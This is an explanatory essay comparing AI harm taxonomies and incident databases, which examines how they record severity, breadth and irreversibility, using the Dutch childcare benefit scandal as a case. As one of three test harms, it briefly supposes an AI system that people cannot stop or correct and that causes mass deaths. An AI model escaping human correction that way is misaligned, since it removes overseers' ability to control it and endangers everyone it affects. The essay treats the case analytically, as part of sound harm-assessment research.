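# Severity, breadth and irreversibility in AI harm taxonomies

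## Sorting harms by kind and measuring how bad they are

A taxonomy of AI harm sorts the damage AI systems do, or could do, into categories. Developers use these taxonomies to look for problems before releasing a product, and researchers use them to label incidents in databases. Most are harm-type taxonomies, which separate harms by kind, such as an insulting stereotype from a refused mortgage, but do not rank them. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) identifies five kinds of harm, based on a review of computing research. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes several similar taxonomies, including one from the AI company DeepMind with six groups and 21 subcategories. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) lists more than 66 types.

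Most taxonomies that sort harms by type leave out how bad a harm is for each person, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. Some schemes include these three separate measures, which could change which risks come first.

### What a list of kinds is for

A list of the kinds of harm helps people notice harms and gives them shared names for them. A team building a speech recogniser will think of transcription errors without help, but it may overlook the extra effort some speakers make to be understood, or what happens to the recordings. Shelby and colleagues had in mind practitioners who know little about harm, and also hoped engineers and policy staff would come to use the same terms. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is meant more for record-keeping. Its framework gives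 analysts shared categories so that they can compare or combine records from different incident databases.

Setting priorities means deciding the order in which risks receive attention, money or legal duties. This is a different task from listing harms, because a list fails when it omits something, while a ranking can include everything and still put the wrong thing first. Shelby and colleagues only classify harms. They call their taxonomy "not prescriptive in its ordering of harms", offer no guidance on how to evaluate harms, and warn against using it alone to quantify how much harm a system may do.

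In practice, sorting harms also affects how much weight they get. Shelby and colleagues concede that taxonomies draw action towards some issues and away from others, and a harm with no category is unlikely to get funding. Counting incidents by category can also hide differences in severity. In the version of the CSET framework that Hoffmann and Frase fitted to one incident database, tangible harm covers any injury, from one "as minor as scraped skin" to death. An analyst who counts incidents in that category would record a scraped knee and an air crash as one entry each. Hoffmann and Frase recognized this gap and left severity and spread to future work.

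### Five kinds of harm

The five kinds of harm that Shelby and colleagues describe are all sociotechnical, meaning they arise from a technical system together with the social setting in which people use it.

Representational harm occurs when a system's output reinforces an unjust hierarchy among social groups. For example, a search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returned a disproportionate number of pictures of Black women. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds information, opportunities or resources, such as when software wrongly denies welfare benefits or mortgages to people of colour more often than to white applicants.

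Quality-of-service harm means that a system works worse for some groups than for others. In one comparison, speech recognisers had a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. People for whom a system works worse have to change the way they talk. Interpersonal harm covers damage to relations between people and to a person's control over their own life. In one case, a woman's former partner kept appearing wherever she went and the air conditioning in her car cut out, and the carmaker's support line told her that a second person was using the car's app.

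Societal harm affects whole social systems, such as politics, culture or the environment. Bots that fake a popular consensus to sway votes are one example. Societal harm is often accumulative, meaning it builds up from many events that are each minor.

A single system can cause several of these kinds of harm at once, and harms of the same kind can differ greatly in severity. For example, the interpersonal harms include a sub-type for diminished health and well-being, which covers both the distress of a woman who kept seeing maternity advertisements after a miscarriage and physical injury from collisions.

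### Five measures

Severity is how bad a harm is for each person or thing it affects. Breadth is how many people, groups or places it reaches. Irreversibility is the degree to which those harmed cannot be restored to their earlier position. Together, these three make up a harm's magnitude. Likelihood is the probability that the harm occurs in a stated period, and catastrophic potential is the chance that a risk produces harm of extreme magnitude.

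Severity, breadth and irreversibility can each change while the others stay the same. If one person gets a faint permanent scar from a machine and another loses an eye to the same type of machine, their injuries differ only in severity. Two real cases from Hoffmann and Frase differ in breadth, though each death was equally severe and irreversible. A self-driving Uber killed one pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, in which an algorithmic system played a part, killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

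Irreversibility is harder to isolate. Suppose two families lose their homes through the same official error and spend the same year in the same shelter. Both win in court, but only one gets its house back, because a developer has already demolished the other's. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists reversibility as a separate dimension of harm, alongside scope, scale and the potential to reoccur.

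Hoffmann and Frase describe a car whose software misses red lights when the sun is at a certain angle. How often its owner drives it changes the likelihood of a collision, but not how bad the collision would be. The likelihood also depends on the period considered, since a 1 per cent chance each year comes to nearly 10 per cent over a decade and about 63 per cent over a century.

Two systems can fail equally often, and usually with the same result, yet differ greatly in catastrophic potential. For example, a factory controller and a power-grid controller might each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. When the factory controller fails, it always kills ten people. When the grid controller fails, it kills ten people in 999 cases out of 1,000, but in the remaining case the blackout spreads and kills a million. The expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year for the factory and about 10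 for the grid, a hundred times as many. Incident records would almost certainly not reveal this gap, because the grid's worst case would happen on average once in 100,000 years.

Many authors draw these distinctions differently. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, defines severity as the "magnitude or intensity of negative impacts". Khan and Prithula treat reversibility and duration as attributes that alter severity, which is reasonable, since a lasting injury is worse for the person who has it. But a reader then can't tell whether a high rating reflects the depth of the harm or its permanence. Keeping the two apart requires judging severity by how bad the harm is while it lasts.

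### Lists, scales and single scores

The five kinds of harm have no inherent order, so representational harm doesn't rank above or below allocative harm. Magnitude compares how bad harms are, so it needs at least an ordinal scale, whose levels are ordered but have no fixed distance between them. Each level also needs an anchor, a concrete description of what it means. Without anchors, one rater may call a harm "major" while another calls the same harm "moderate".

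*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a five-level scale with anchors for different types of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", covers more than one million deaths, an existential threat to humanity, financial losses of $100 billion or more, and a total surveillance state. These anchors let raters compare different kinds of harm, but deciding which harms belong at the same level requires judgment. A death toll also combines severity with breadth, so the scale measures something closer to magnitude than to severity alone.

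A ministry with one budget must compare unlike risks somehow, and merging a scheme's scales into one score lets it do so. Publishing the score at least lets outsiders see and criticize the comparison. But merging also loses information. If severity and breadth each run from 1 to 5 and an assessor adds them, one person's death (5 and 1) ties with a trivial annoyance for millions (1 and 5).

Averages of ordinal ratings can also rank harms differently depending on which numbers are assigned to the levels. Khan and Prithula's paper codes how eleven ethical theories regard each category of harm, as a direct, indirect or conditional wrong, and averages the codes. Its averages correspond to 3, 2 and 1 points, which leaves environmental harm (six direct, five conditional) and reputational harm (five direct, two indirect, four conditional) tied at 2.09. But the codes set an order and not the distances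 between levels, so other numbers in the same order would be equally valid. Environmental harm leads by 29 points to 28 if the levels are worth 4, 2 and 1, while reputational harm leads by 30 to 29 if they are worth 4, 3 and 1. These codes concern ethical disapproval, not severity, but averages of severity levels would have the same problem.

Multiplying severity by likelihood can hide important differences between risks. Ten certain deaths every year and a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of a million deaths both come to ten expected deaths a year. A society can absorb the steady toll and learn from it, but after a million deaths it may have no chance to correct its mistakes. This is one reason some writers want irreversibility to be weighted separately.

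### Three test harms

Three cases make these distinctions easier to apply.

Harm A is an invented case in which an image generator shows millions of users stereotyped pictures of occupations, where every nurse is a woman and every surgeon a white man. It matches a sub-type in Shelby and colleagues' scheme, and the research they reviewed had already found gender stereotypes about professions in language and vision systems.

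Harm B happened in the Netherlands, where the state helps parents pay for formal childcare. About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Amnesty International's *Xenophobe Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authority used a model to score applications by their risk of being incorrect. Staff then checked the cases it selected by hand. Hoffmann and Frase write that the system "wrongfully accused thousands of families" and treated a second nationality as a sign of risk. Dutch official papers are more exact. The model's indicator recorded whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, while the tax authority's files held data on dual nationality that it should no longer have kept. The data protection authority judged the model's use of nationality discriminatory, and the trade publication Computable reported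 a fine of €2.75 million over the tax authority's handling of nationality data.

Officials made the accusations and stopped the payments. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament of 3 July, lists the conduct that can make a parent a victim: officials ended the benefit without looking at the individual case, demanded far too many documents, ran "zero tolerance" investigations, did not ask for missing papers, or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity. Thousands of households fell into debt.

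According to the Ministerie van Financiën's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), 69,577 parents had applied for redress by the end of 2025, and the state had recognised 43,753 as victims. That number counts everyone the benefits office wronged, including parents whose files the model had not picked out, so it overstates the harm the model alone did. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly, which would leave fewer than 24,000 victims. The state secretary, Sandra Palmen, rejected NRC's report. She argued that postal records show only that the office sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent answered it.

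Repair has been slow, and money cannot give families back the years they spent in debt. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400. The Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026), published government answers that put total payments at more than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025. By June 2026, more than 20,000 parents had claimed for further damage, which can include lost income, medical costs and the loss of a home. The government aims to finish paying by the end of 2027.

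Harm C is hypothetical: people lose control of an AI system, cannot stop or correct it, and its actions cause mass deaths.

| | A: stereotyped images | B: Dutch childcare benefit | C: loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Representational | Allocative, with discrimination | No close fit; nearest to interpersonal (physical harm) and societal |
| Severity | Low for each viewer | High: debt, sometimes loss of a home | Extreme: death |
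| Breadth | Millions of users | Tens of thousands of parents, and their families | Very large, possibly everyone |
| Irreversibility | Low for the images, uncertain for the beliefs they feed | Partial: money comes back, lost years do not | Total |
| Likelihood | Near certain while the generator is in use | Has already happened | Unknown, with no past cases to count |

The row for kind doesn't rank the three harms. Loss of control ranks first by severity, followed by the Dutch case and then the images, but it ranks last by likelihood. The images rank above the Dutch case by breadth. If they slowly shape who applies for which job, their low severity rating may understate the harm, as it can with any accumulative harm.

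A merged score would rank the harms, but the rank of loss of control would depend almost entirely on the likelihood assigned to it. If the event would kill a million people, a yearly chance of one in 100,000 means ten expected deaths a year, and a chance of one in 1,000 means a thousand. Two assessors could therefore agree on every other cell of the table and still disagree about which harm ranks first.

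## The Shelby taxonomy of sociotechnical harms and its successors

Shelby and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, wanted to know how computing researchers describe harm. They derived the five types above from a review of other researchers' papers about harm and did not study victims or incidents directly. A harm that the field rarely wrote about therefore had little chance of getting its own category.

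### How 172 sources became five types

In February 2022 the team searched the ACM Guide to Computing Literature, a large index of computing research, for phrases such as "algorithmic harm" and "representational harm". The search found 118 papers, or 85 without duplicates. The team found 125 more by following citations and searching the publications of non-governmental and professional organisations. It then dropped 38 sources that did not meet its criteria or had no full text, leaving 172 papers and frameworks.

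Two researchers independently read the sources and noted how each one described harm. They gave each new idea a code, or short label, and stopped adding sources when further reading produced no new codes. About 80 per cent of the articles described more than one type of harm. The team grouped the codes into themes through repeated discussion, using reflexive thematic analysis, a method in which researchers accept that their own outlook affects the result. They merged codes that meant the same thing, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury". If a group of codes had a dominant term, judged by how often authors cited it, that term became the category's name.

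Representational, allocative and quality-of-service harm were already standard terms in machine learning research. Interpersonal and societal harm took shape only during the sorting.

| Type | Codes at first | Final sub-types |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | 14 | Stereotyping, demeaning, erasing or alienating social groups; denying people the chance to identify themselves; treating social categories as natural facts |
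| Allocative | 11 | Opportunity loss; economic loss |
| Quality-of-service | 10 | Alienation; increased labour; loss of service or benefit |
| Interpersonal | 66 | Loss of agency or control; technology-facilitated violence; diminished health and well-being; privacy violation |
| Societal | 68 | Information; cultural; political and civic; macro socio-economic; environmental |

Interpersonal and societal harm account for 134 of the 169 codes but only nine of the 20 sub-types, or about 15 codes per sub-type, compared with about three in the other types. These counts show that some categories are much broader than others, but not how much harm each type does, because a code represents an idea in the literature rather than a victim. For representational harm, the team took its sub-types from an existing taxonomy for image-tagging software. It kept "alienating social groups" even though no other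 work in the collection described that harm. Weapons of war, by contrast, share a sub-type with propaganda bots.

Shelby et al. acknowledge that they reviewed mainly academic work in English, which favours Western perspectives, and did not survey the advocacy of affected communities. They also concede that these limits influence which experiences people recognise as harm at all.

### Breadth and severity inside the categories

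Shelby and colleagues don't assign a severity level or a number of victims to any of their five types of harm, but their definition of societal harm does involve breadth. They describe the types as covering effects on everything from individuals to whole societies, with societal harms at the broadest level. Quoting the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, they write that these harms reflect the "widespread, repetitive or accumulative character" of algorithmic systems. A harm therefore counts as societal partly because it reaches many people or happens many times.

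As a result, a harm can change type just by spreading. If a language model imitates one artist's ideas and her sales fall, she suffers an economic loss, which is an allocative harm. If image generators undermine a whole creative economy, the harm is macro socio-economic, which is a societal harm. The taxonomy classifies these cases differently, although they differ mainly in how many artists lost income. Similarly, a shop that violates a customer's privacy by inferring her pregnancy from her purchases commits an interpersonal harm, while a state that watches a whole population commits a political and civic harm.

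Severity can also move a harm from one type to another. Poor speech recognition is a quality-of-service harm when it makes a voice assistant tiresome to use. If an employer uses the same software on video job applications, the authors note, its errors can stigmatise applicants and lead to allocative harm, such as losing the chance of a job.

Shelby et al. give irreversibility the least attention. Their closest remark is that algorithmic profiling gets worse when people have too little ability to contest a decision or have it remedied. That ability affects whether people can undo a harm, but the taxonomy has no place to record it.

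The widest categories group very unequal harms. Political and civic harms include propaganda bots, errors in court transcripts, wrongful arrests, election interference and the use of algorithmic systems as weapons of war. These belong together because they all concern how people govern or how states treat people. But a transcript error that a clerk corrects the next morning would get the same label as an air strike on a village.

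The sub-type name "loss of agency or control" can also be misleading, because it refers to a person's control over their own life. The taxonomy's examples include a photo app that distracted someone during the working day by showing them a picture of their dead mother, recommendation systems that draw people towards harmful identities, and creators who change their work to avoid losing visibility. Someone recording the loss-of-control case from the previous section might choose this heading because of its wording, which would put mass death in the same sub-type as an upsetting photograph.

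### The argument for keeping classification and ranking apart

Shelby and colleagues deliberately limited their taxonomy to sorting harms. Because practitioners work in different settings and face different problems, the researchers did not want to reduce the variety of existing methods by prescribing one use of the taxonomy. They expected organisations to add it to their existing assessment processes. They also consider it a mistake to treat the list as final.

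Shelby and colleagues knew of other research on severity. They cite a 2021 framework by Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues on the severity of harmful online content as one of several taxonomies that each cover a particular area.

There are good arguments for this separation besides theirs. Two people can agree that a refused mortgage is an allocative harm and a sexist caption a representational one without agreeing on which is worse, so shared categories can be useful to groups that would never accept a shared ranking. Ranking harms also requires a view of ethics. Ranking them by permanence, for example, would mean taking a side among ethical theories, since Khan and Prithula compared how eleven of them treat reversibility and found that they disagree. Utilitarians judge acts by their total effect on well-being, so they give a permanent loss more weight than a temporary one. Deontologists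 judge acts by whether they respect moral duties, so they consider a wrongful act wrong even if someone undoes the damage.

Severity also depends more on the case than on the category. A stereotype in a program that writes bedtime stories probably does less damage than the same stereotype in software that shortlists job applicants. A ranking based on 172 sources would mostly reflect what computing researchers had written about by 2022. Sorting harms first and grading their severity later can work, as it did for the MIT list of 24 risks, which experts rated for severity in a separate study.

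A user would struggle to set priorities from the taxonomy's categories alone. Suppose a Dutch official had checked the childcare benefit model against the taxonomy before the tax authority used it. She might have ticked economic loss, opportunity loss, loss of agency (because parents could not easily contest the profiling) and political and civic harm (because the model threatened civil liberties). For a telephone assistant that misunderstood some accents and sometimes gave wrong answers, she might have ticked alienation, increased labour, loss of service and information harm. Each system would have four ticks, although only the benefit model could drive thousands of families into debt.

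Shelby and her colleagues would refer a user of the taxonomy to her own organisation's assessment process. One suitable method is failure mode and effects analysis, a technique from safety engineering. Engineers list a system's functions, work out how each could go wrong, and identify the causes and effects of each failure to decide which to deal with first. Shalaleh Rismani, Renee Shelby and others examined this technique for machine learning in a separate 2023 paper.

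But this only helps if the organisation's process grades harm to the people its systems affect. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, observe that traditional taxonomies focus on harm to a company, a public body or a nation. A tax authority that graded risks by legal costs and bad press could have rated the benefit model as a minor risk for years, because the harm fell on parents. A small firm may have no assessment process to add the taxonomy to.

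The argument for separation justifies leaving out a ranking, but not the facts that a ranking needs. Recording how many households lost money, how much each one lost and whether they got it back does not rank anything. If nobody records these facts at the time, a later analyst has to search court files and news reports for them, and some will have disappeared.

This objection is weaker for teams that want to anticipate harm, which is the use Shelby and colleagues had in mind. They point out that practitioners often have to do this before a product has users or even a prototype. Any victim count would then be a guess, and a precise-looking guess could mislead people more than no number. The objection is much stronger for databases of past incidents.

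### What other schemes record

Other researchers faced the same choice in their taxonomies. The Shelby taxonomy draws on a slightly older taxonomy of language-model risks, which Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published as a report in 2021 and as a conference paper in 2022. Abercrombie and colleagues single out its distinction between observed risks and those only anticipated, which concerns likelihood rather than magnitude.

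In a 2023 paper on safety evaluation, Weidinger and colleagues distinguished three layers: what a model can do, how people interact with it, and how it affects the wider systems around it. The third layer is the closest to breadth. Evaluators can use it to decide where to look for harm, but it doesn't measure how many people a harm reaches.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk in terms of the magnitude and likelihood of harm in its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), and recommends that organisations prioritise risks by projected impact. A 2024 profile applies the framework to generative AI. NIST leaves each organisation to estimate the impact of its own systems, which makes sense for a general framework but means that two organisations can rate the same harm differently.

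The remaining schemes are the taxonomies by Abercrombie and colleagues and by Khan and Prithula, and a study of reported incidents by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). The table shows what each scheme records about the three parts of magnitude.

| Scheme | Severity | Breadth | Irreversibility | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues (2023) | No | Only in the definition of societal harm | No | None |
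| Weidinger and colleagues (2021, 2022) | No | No | No | Whether a risk is observed or anticipated |
| Weidinger and colleagues (2023) | No | Only as a layer for wider systems | No | Where evaluators should test |
| NIST (2023, 2024) | Part of one estimate of impact, made by the user | Part of the same estimate | No separate measure | Likelihood |
| Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) | No | Only in some categories, such as damage to public health | No | Whether a harm is actual or potential |
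| Li and colleagues (2025) | Used to select harms, then not recorded | Roughly, by type of victim | No | How the harm came about |
| Khan and Prithula (2026) | No levels | Only as "scalability", outside the list of harms | Yes, one rank for each category | Duration; the views of ethical theories |

### A taxonomy for the public

Abercrombie and colleagues wanted a taxonomy that journalists, campaigners and ordinary citizens could use as well as experts. More than 25 volunteers worked on it from June 2023, starting from over 1,500 incidents and issues in the AIAAIC Repository, a public record of harm from AI and other automated systems. The taxonomy has nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms. Its seven stated aims include clarity, flexibility and machine readability, but not grading harms.

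To test the categories, the volunteers classified 39 incidents over nine rounds between February and April 2024, producing more than 1,000 annotations. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 when everyone agrees, and revised definitions where they had disagreed, though they expect never to reach 1. Rating severity as well would have added another source of disagreement, which is a practical reason to leave it out of a taxonomy meant for the public.

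However, the result can put harms of very different magnitude under one heading. The definition of "loss of life" covers accidental or deliberate deaths, "including suicide, extinction or cessation", so one person's death and the end of the human species get the same label. An annotator can mark each as actual or potential, as in the CSET framework, but can't record that one is billions of times larger.

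Elsewhere the volunteers did put harms in different categories according to breadth, as in the Shelby taxonomy. "Personal health deterioration" is a physical harm and "damage to public health" is a societal one, and according to the paper the second is likely to occur when the first affects a large number of people.

The authors also write that risk models should use both the likelihood and the expected harm of an incident, and that their taxonomy's wide coverage makes it better equipped to estimate risks and prioritise mitigation. Wide coverage helps, but it doesn't supply a value for expected harm. They later call the taxonomy "mostly descriptive" and warn that an oversimplified taxonomy can lead people to misunderstand how severe a harm is. Their overview of earlier work lists severity as a feature of the OECD's scheme, so they had an example of how to include it.

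### Counting incidents

Li and colleagues do set priorities, by counting incidents. They drew on the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database, kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault, and hand-coded each one for who was harmed, what the harm was and what had gone wrong. They start from NIST's advice to prioritise risks by projected impact. Because impact is complex to assess, they propose guiding the assessment by how often a risk causes harm and who is at risk.

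Impersonation and identity theft appear 108 times in their data, political manipulation 95 times and loss of life five times. If priorities were based on frequency alone, impersonation would rank far above death. The type of victim adds some information about breadth, because the coders distinguished individuals and organisations from communities and society. But the "society" code doesn't show how many people were affected. The coders recorded harm to society in all but one of the political and economic cases, and a fake image that few voters saw could get the same code as one that millions saw.

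Li and colleagues judged severity only while preparing the data. They allowed at most two harms per incident, and when an incident had more, they kept the two most severe, based on the size of the victim group and the magnitude of the possible harm. The coding scheme has no field for that judgment, and it is hard to see why, since the coders had already made it.

The counts also mix harms that happened with harms that might have happened, which is a weakness for anyone setting priorities. When reports did not make clear whether harm had occurred, the coders assumed the worst case, a reasonable rule for mapping possible harms. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and the coders treated it as though the decision had been wrong and the user had suffered greatly.

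The paper also acknowledges other gaps. Both databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that accumulate, such as the slow devaluation of human creativity, rarely appear. Deepfakes may be overrepresented because they attract news coverage, and secret use of AI at work may be underrepresented because people hide it. The stereotyped images in the previous section's first test case would probably be underrepresented too, since their damage builds up without any event that a newspaper would report.

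Li and colleagues say their recommendations aim at some of the "most prevalent and/or severe harms" in their analysis, and name harms to autonomy, psychological harms, and harms to human rights and civil liberties. Autonomy has the highest count of their 12 categories, with 178 cases, while human rights and civil liberties ranks tenth, with 14. Including the latter makes sense if severity matters, as it should, but readers can't check the judgment about severity against the data.

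### Ranking whole categories by permanence

Khan and Prithula are the only ones in the table to grade irreversibility directly. They argue that a harm is ethically worse if nobody can repair it or compensate for it. They also include duration, because the effects of a lasting harm accumulate. They rank their 11 categories from the least reversible to the most. Environmental harm comes first, because extinction is permanent and an ecosystem may need centuries to recover. Damage to infrastructure is second, physical and medical harm third and psychological harm fourth. Financial and occupational harm comes last.

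The reasons for the measure are sound, but applying it to whole categories creates problems. Physical and medical harm gets a single rank, though it includes both deaths and minor injuries that heal. Infrastructure's rank is even harder to defend. The paper describes a failed dam or bridge as partly reversible, though expensive to rebuild, and adds that loss of life can make the harm irreversible. But loss of life is a physical harm, and the paper ranks physical and medical harm one place lower than infrastructure.

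Shelby et al. treat breadth separately from their categories of harm. "Scalability" is one of several "meta-harms", factors that affect how harm spreads or grows but are not harms themselves. It describes harms that are minor for each person but become severe across a population. This is a useful way to think about stereotyped images, but Shelby et al. do not attach a scale to it, so it can't change the position of any category.

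The Dutch case shows that a rank for a whole category of harm may not fit a particular case. Khan and Prithula rank financial harm last because restitution, new work, insurance or welfare can usually reverse it. The state is now compensating the Dutch parents, but the money undoes only part of their loss. An assessor who relied on the category would have expected the harm to be among the easiest to undo, but asking what each household could recover, and how soon, would have given them reason to expect the opposite.

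## The AI Incident Database: severity recorded, dropped and restored

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of news stories and other reports about AI systems that caused harm or came close to it. Anyone can submit a report. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the database, reviews submissions and groups reports of the same event into one incident. The collection held about 540 incidents in June 2023, and a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) now covers 1,600.

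*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the AI Incident Database's own fields with those of the AIAAIC Repository and found that neither had one for severity. Outside researchers have rated severity instead. CSET's annotators gave 100 incidents a severity level in 2021, CSET dropped severity from its 2023 edition, and the MIT tracker has since restored it, using a language model to assign the ratings.

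### The 2021 scale

Two CSET annotators independently classified each of the 100 incidents, and colleagues then reviewed their work. Each incident received one overall severity level. The definitions and counts below come from the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, a summary of those annotations.

| Level | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor inconvenience or expense, easy to remedy | 46 |
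| Minor | Limited damage to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties | 19 |
| Moderate | People injured but not killed, or a material effect on financial, property, social or political interests or on civil liberties | 12 |
| Severe | A small number of people gravely injured or killed, or significant disruption of those interests or liberties on at least a regional or national scale | 6 |
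| Critical | Many people killed, or serious disruption of financial, property, social or political interests on a national or global scale | None listed |
| Unclear or unknown | | 16 |

The counts add up to 99, and the summary lists at most five values for each field, so the missing incident could be a critical one. About two-thirds of the incidents were negligible or minor, so a raw count of incidents would mostly reflect small harms.

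CSET's "severity" is closer to magnitude, because the number of people killed separates a severe accident from a critical one. For financial, social or political damage, the wording rises from "materially" to "significantly" to "seriously". Annotators would find these terms hard to tell apart, so the rating depends mostly on geographic scale. Irreversibility appears only in the lowest level, where negligible harm must be easy to remedy, so a lost fingertip and a broken finger that healed would probably both have been rated moderate.

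Every level from minor upwards also covers harm that nearly happened. A self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and one that missed her by a few centimetres could both be rated severe. This helps someone looking for dangerous systems, since both cars have the same fault, but not someone who wants to know how much damage AI has done. CSET recorded separately whether harm had occurred. Annotators found that 41 incidents had caused harm and 15 were near misses, but they could not tell for the other 44.

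The annotations are also inconsistent. Eight incidents involved at least one death, and by definition any death makes an incident severe or critical. But annotators rated only six incidents severe and at most one critical, so at least one fatal incident must have received a lower rating or none, despite two annotators and a review.

Some harms fit the scale badly. Annotators found psychological harm in 18 incidents, one more than physical harm, but none of the definitions mentions distress. The definitions of minor, moderate and severe harm include civil liberties, but the definition of critical harm does not. The Dutch childcare benefit case would probably be severe, because it disrupted family finances across a country. Loss of control would be critical, but so would a single disaster that killed several hundred people, because "many" has no upper limit.

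### Tangible and intangible harm

Hoffmann and Frase developed the 2023 edition after a year of annotating about 100 incidents. They don't say outright why they removed the old scale, but they write that research on how to measure severity and spread is continuing, "in particular for intangible harm". The difficulty of measuring these is the best available explanation for the scale's removal.

Tangible harm, such as a broken arm, a wrecked car or lost wages, is material. An outsider can observe it, confirm it afterwards and usually measure it. Intangible harm generally can't be observed directly, although its cause and consequences sometimes can. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a child who sees a violent video on YouTube. A witness can see the video and the child's tears, but the harm could occur even if the child didn't cry or was alone. Months later, nobody could confirm it by examining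 the child, as a doctor can with an old fracture.

CSET's annotators agreed most often about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harm. In October 2020, for example, an AI-powered camera that a Scottish football club used to broadcast its matches kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and missed the play. Some people would say the fans were disappointed, while others would say the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress. Annotators who can't agree that a harm occurred have no common basis for deciding how bad it was.

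The difficulty also affected how the 2023 edition treats intangible harm. For tangible harm, annotators distinguish harm that happened, near misses and problems that might cause harm later. Hoffmann and Frase dropped this distinction for intangible harm because the boundaries were less clear and news reports often lacked the necessary detail.

They also set different rules for victims. A victim of tangible harm, such as a misdiagnosed patient, must be potentially identifiable. For intangible harm, annotators need only describe a group. For example, Google's advertising system showed advertisements for criminal-record checks more often on searches for names that suggested a Black person. This rule lets annotators record discrimination that has no named victim, but it makes breadth hard to measure, because nobody knows how many members of the group the advertisements affected.

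CSET kept three types of intangible harm: detrimental content such as hate speech, differential treatment, and violations of rights or democratic norms. It kept these partly because annotators could tell fairly easily whether they had occurred. Psychological harm, which the 2021 annotators had found in nearly a fifth of incidents, did not get its own category, though Hoffmann and Frase may add it later.

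The 2023 edition has no severity levels, so its users mostly have counts to work with. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* list 43 incidents with differential treatment by race and 21 by sex. These counts help show who is affected, but not how severely.

The measurement problem is a good reason not to grade distress or loss of trust with a single number, but a much weaker reason to stop grading deaths, injuries and financial losses, which the annotators agreed on more easily. The 2023 edition still records how many people were injured, so an analyst could, with some work, rebuild part of a scale for tangible harm.

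### A language model as the rater

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that Mylius built as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. He built it mainly because the number of incident reports could soon far exceed what people can classify by hand. Software can also apply a new taxonomy to every old incident.

The original tool used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model in two steps. The model first summarised the reports of an incident and identified the harms. It then rated the severity of each harm from a structured list, without seeing the original reports, because Mylius had found that commentary in them contributed to misclassifications. The model also wrote a short justification for each decision so that people could trace its errors.

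Mylius's ten categories, based on CSET's work, include physical harm, financial loss, differential treatment and environmental damage. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the tracker's developers have since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation and abuse, bringing the total to 13. The company Arcola AI runs the classification. Each category has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and level 4 is called severe.

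Mylius gave the severity levels measurable criteria, which CSET's 2021 scale lacked. The survey of 272 experts described earlier reuses Mylius's scale. The catastrophic level on that scale starts above a million deaths, so a disaster as large as the Boeing crashes would fall well short of it, though it could have reached the highest level on the 2021 scale.

Separate ratings also let an analyst see that a fraud cost a lot of money and injured nobody. But "negligible" covers both trivial harm and no reported harm of that type. An incident that involves only fraud is still rated negligible for physical harm, so averaging all the ratings in a category would make that type of harm look milder than it is.

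Comparisons between categories are more doubtful, because Mylius doesn't claim that a given level is equally bad in every category. But the tracker lets users sort incidents by their highest rating in any category and filter for severe or catastrophic harm of any type. Both functions are useful only if a level 4 privacy violation and a level 4 injury deserve similar attention.

There is still little published evidence that the ratings are reliable. In early spot-checks, Mylius estimated that about 20 per cent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Disagreement was more common in qualitative categories and much wider for certain incidents. On a five-level scale, a two-point error can cause a level 2 harm to be rated as severe.

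The MIT AI Risk Initiative now states that the tool agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and refers to a forthcoming article. The initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a systematic validation study as incomplete. Outsiders cannot judge the claim until the article appears. Matching human agreement may also be a modest achievement where people disagree a lot. *AI Harmonics* cites research by Kevin Paeth and colleagues, who found that the database's curators often gave the same incident different severity ratings because they had incomplete information.

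The tracker's main findings so far concern the causes of incidents more than their severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents linked to fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share that people caused intentionally. The share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of reported incidents.

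*Harm Severity*, an earlier summary from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, reports that toxic and malicious content became more severe over seven years, with fewer negligible ratings each year. Only one incident scored above negligible for direct environmental damage, whereas Khan and Prithula rank environmental harm as the least reversible. What counts as an incident may partly explain this contrast. The AIAAIC Repository lists smog from gas turbines at a data centre owned by xAI, but Agarwal and Nene object that no AI application caused the smog.

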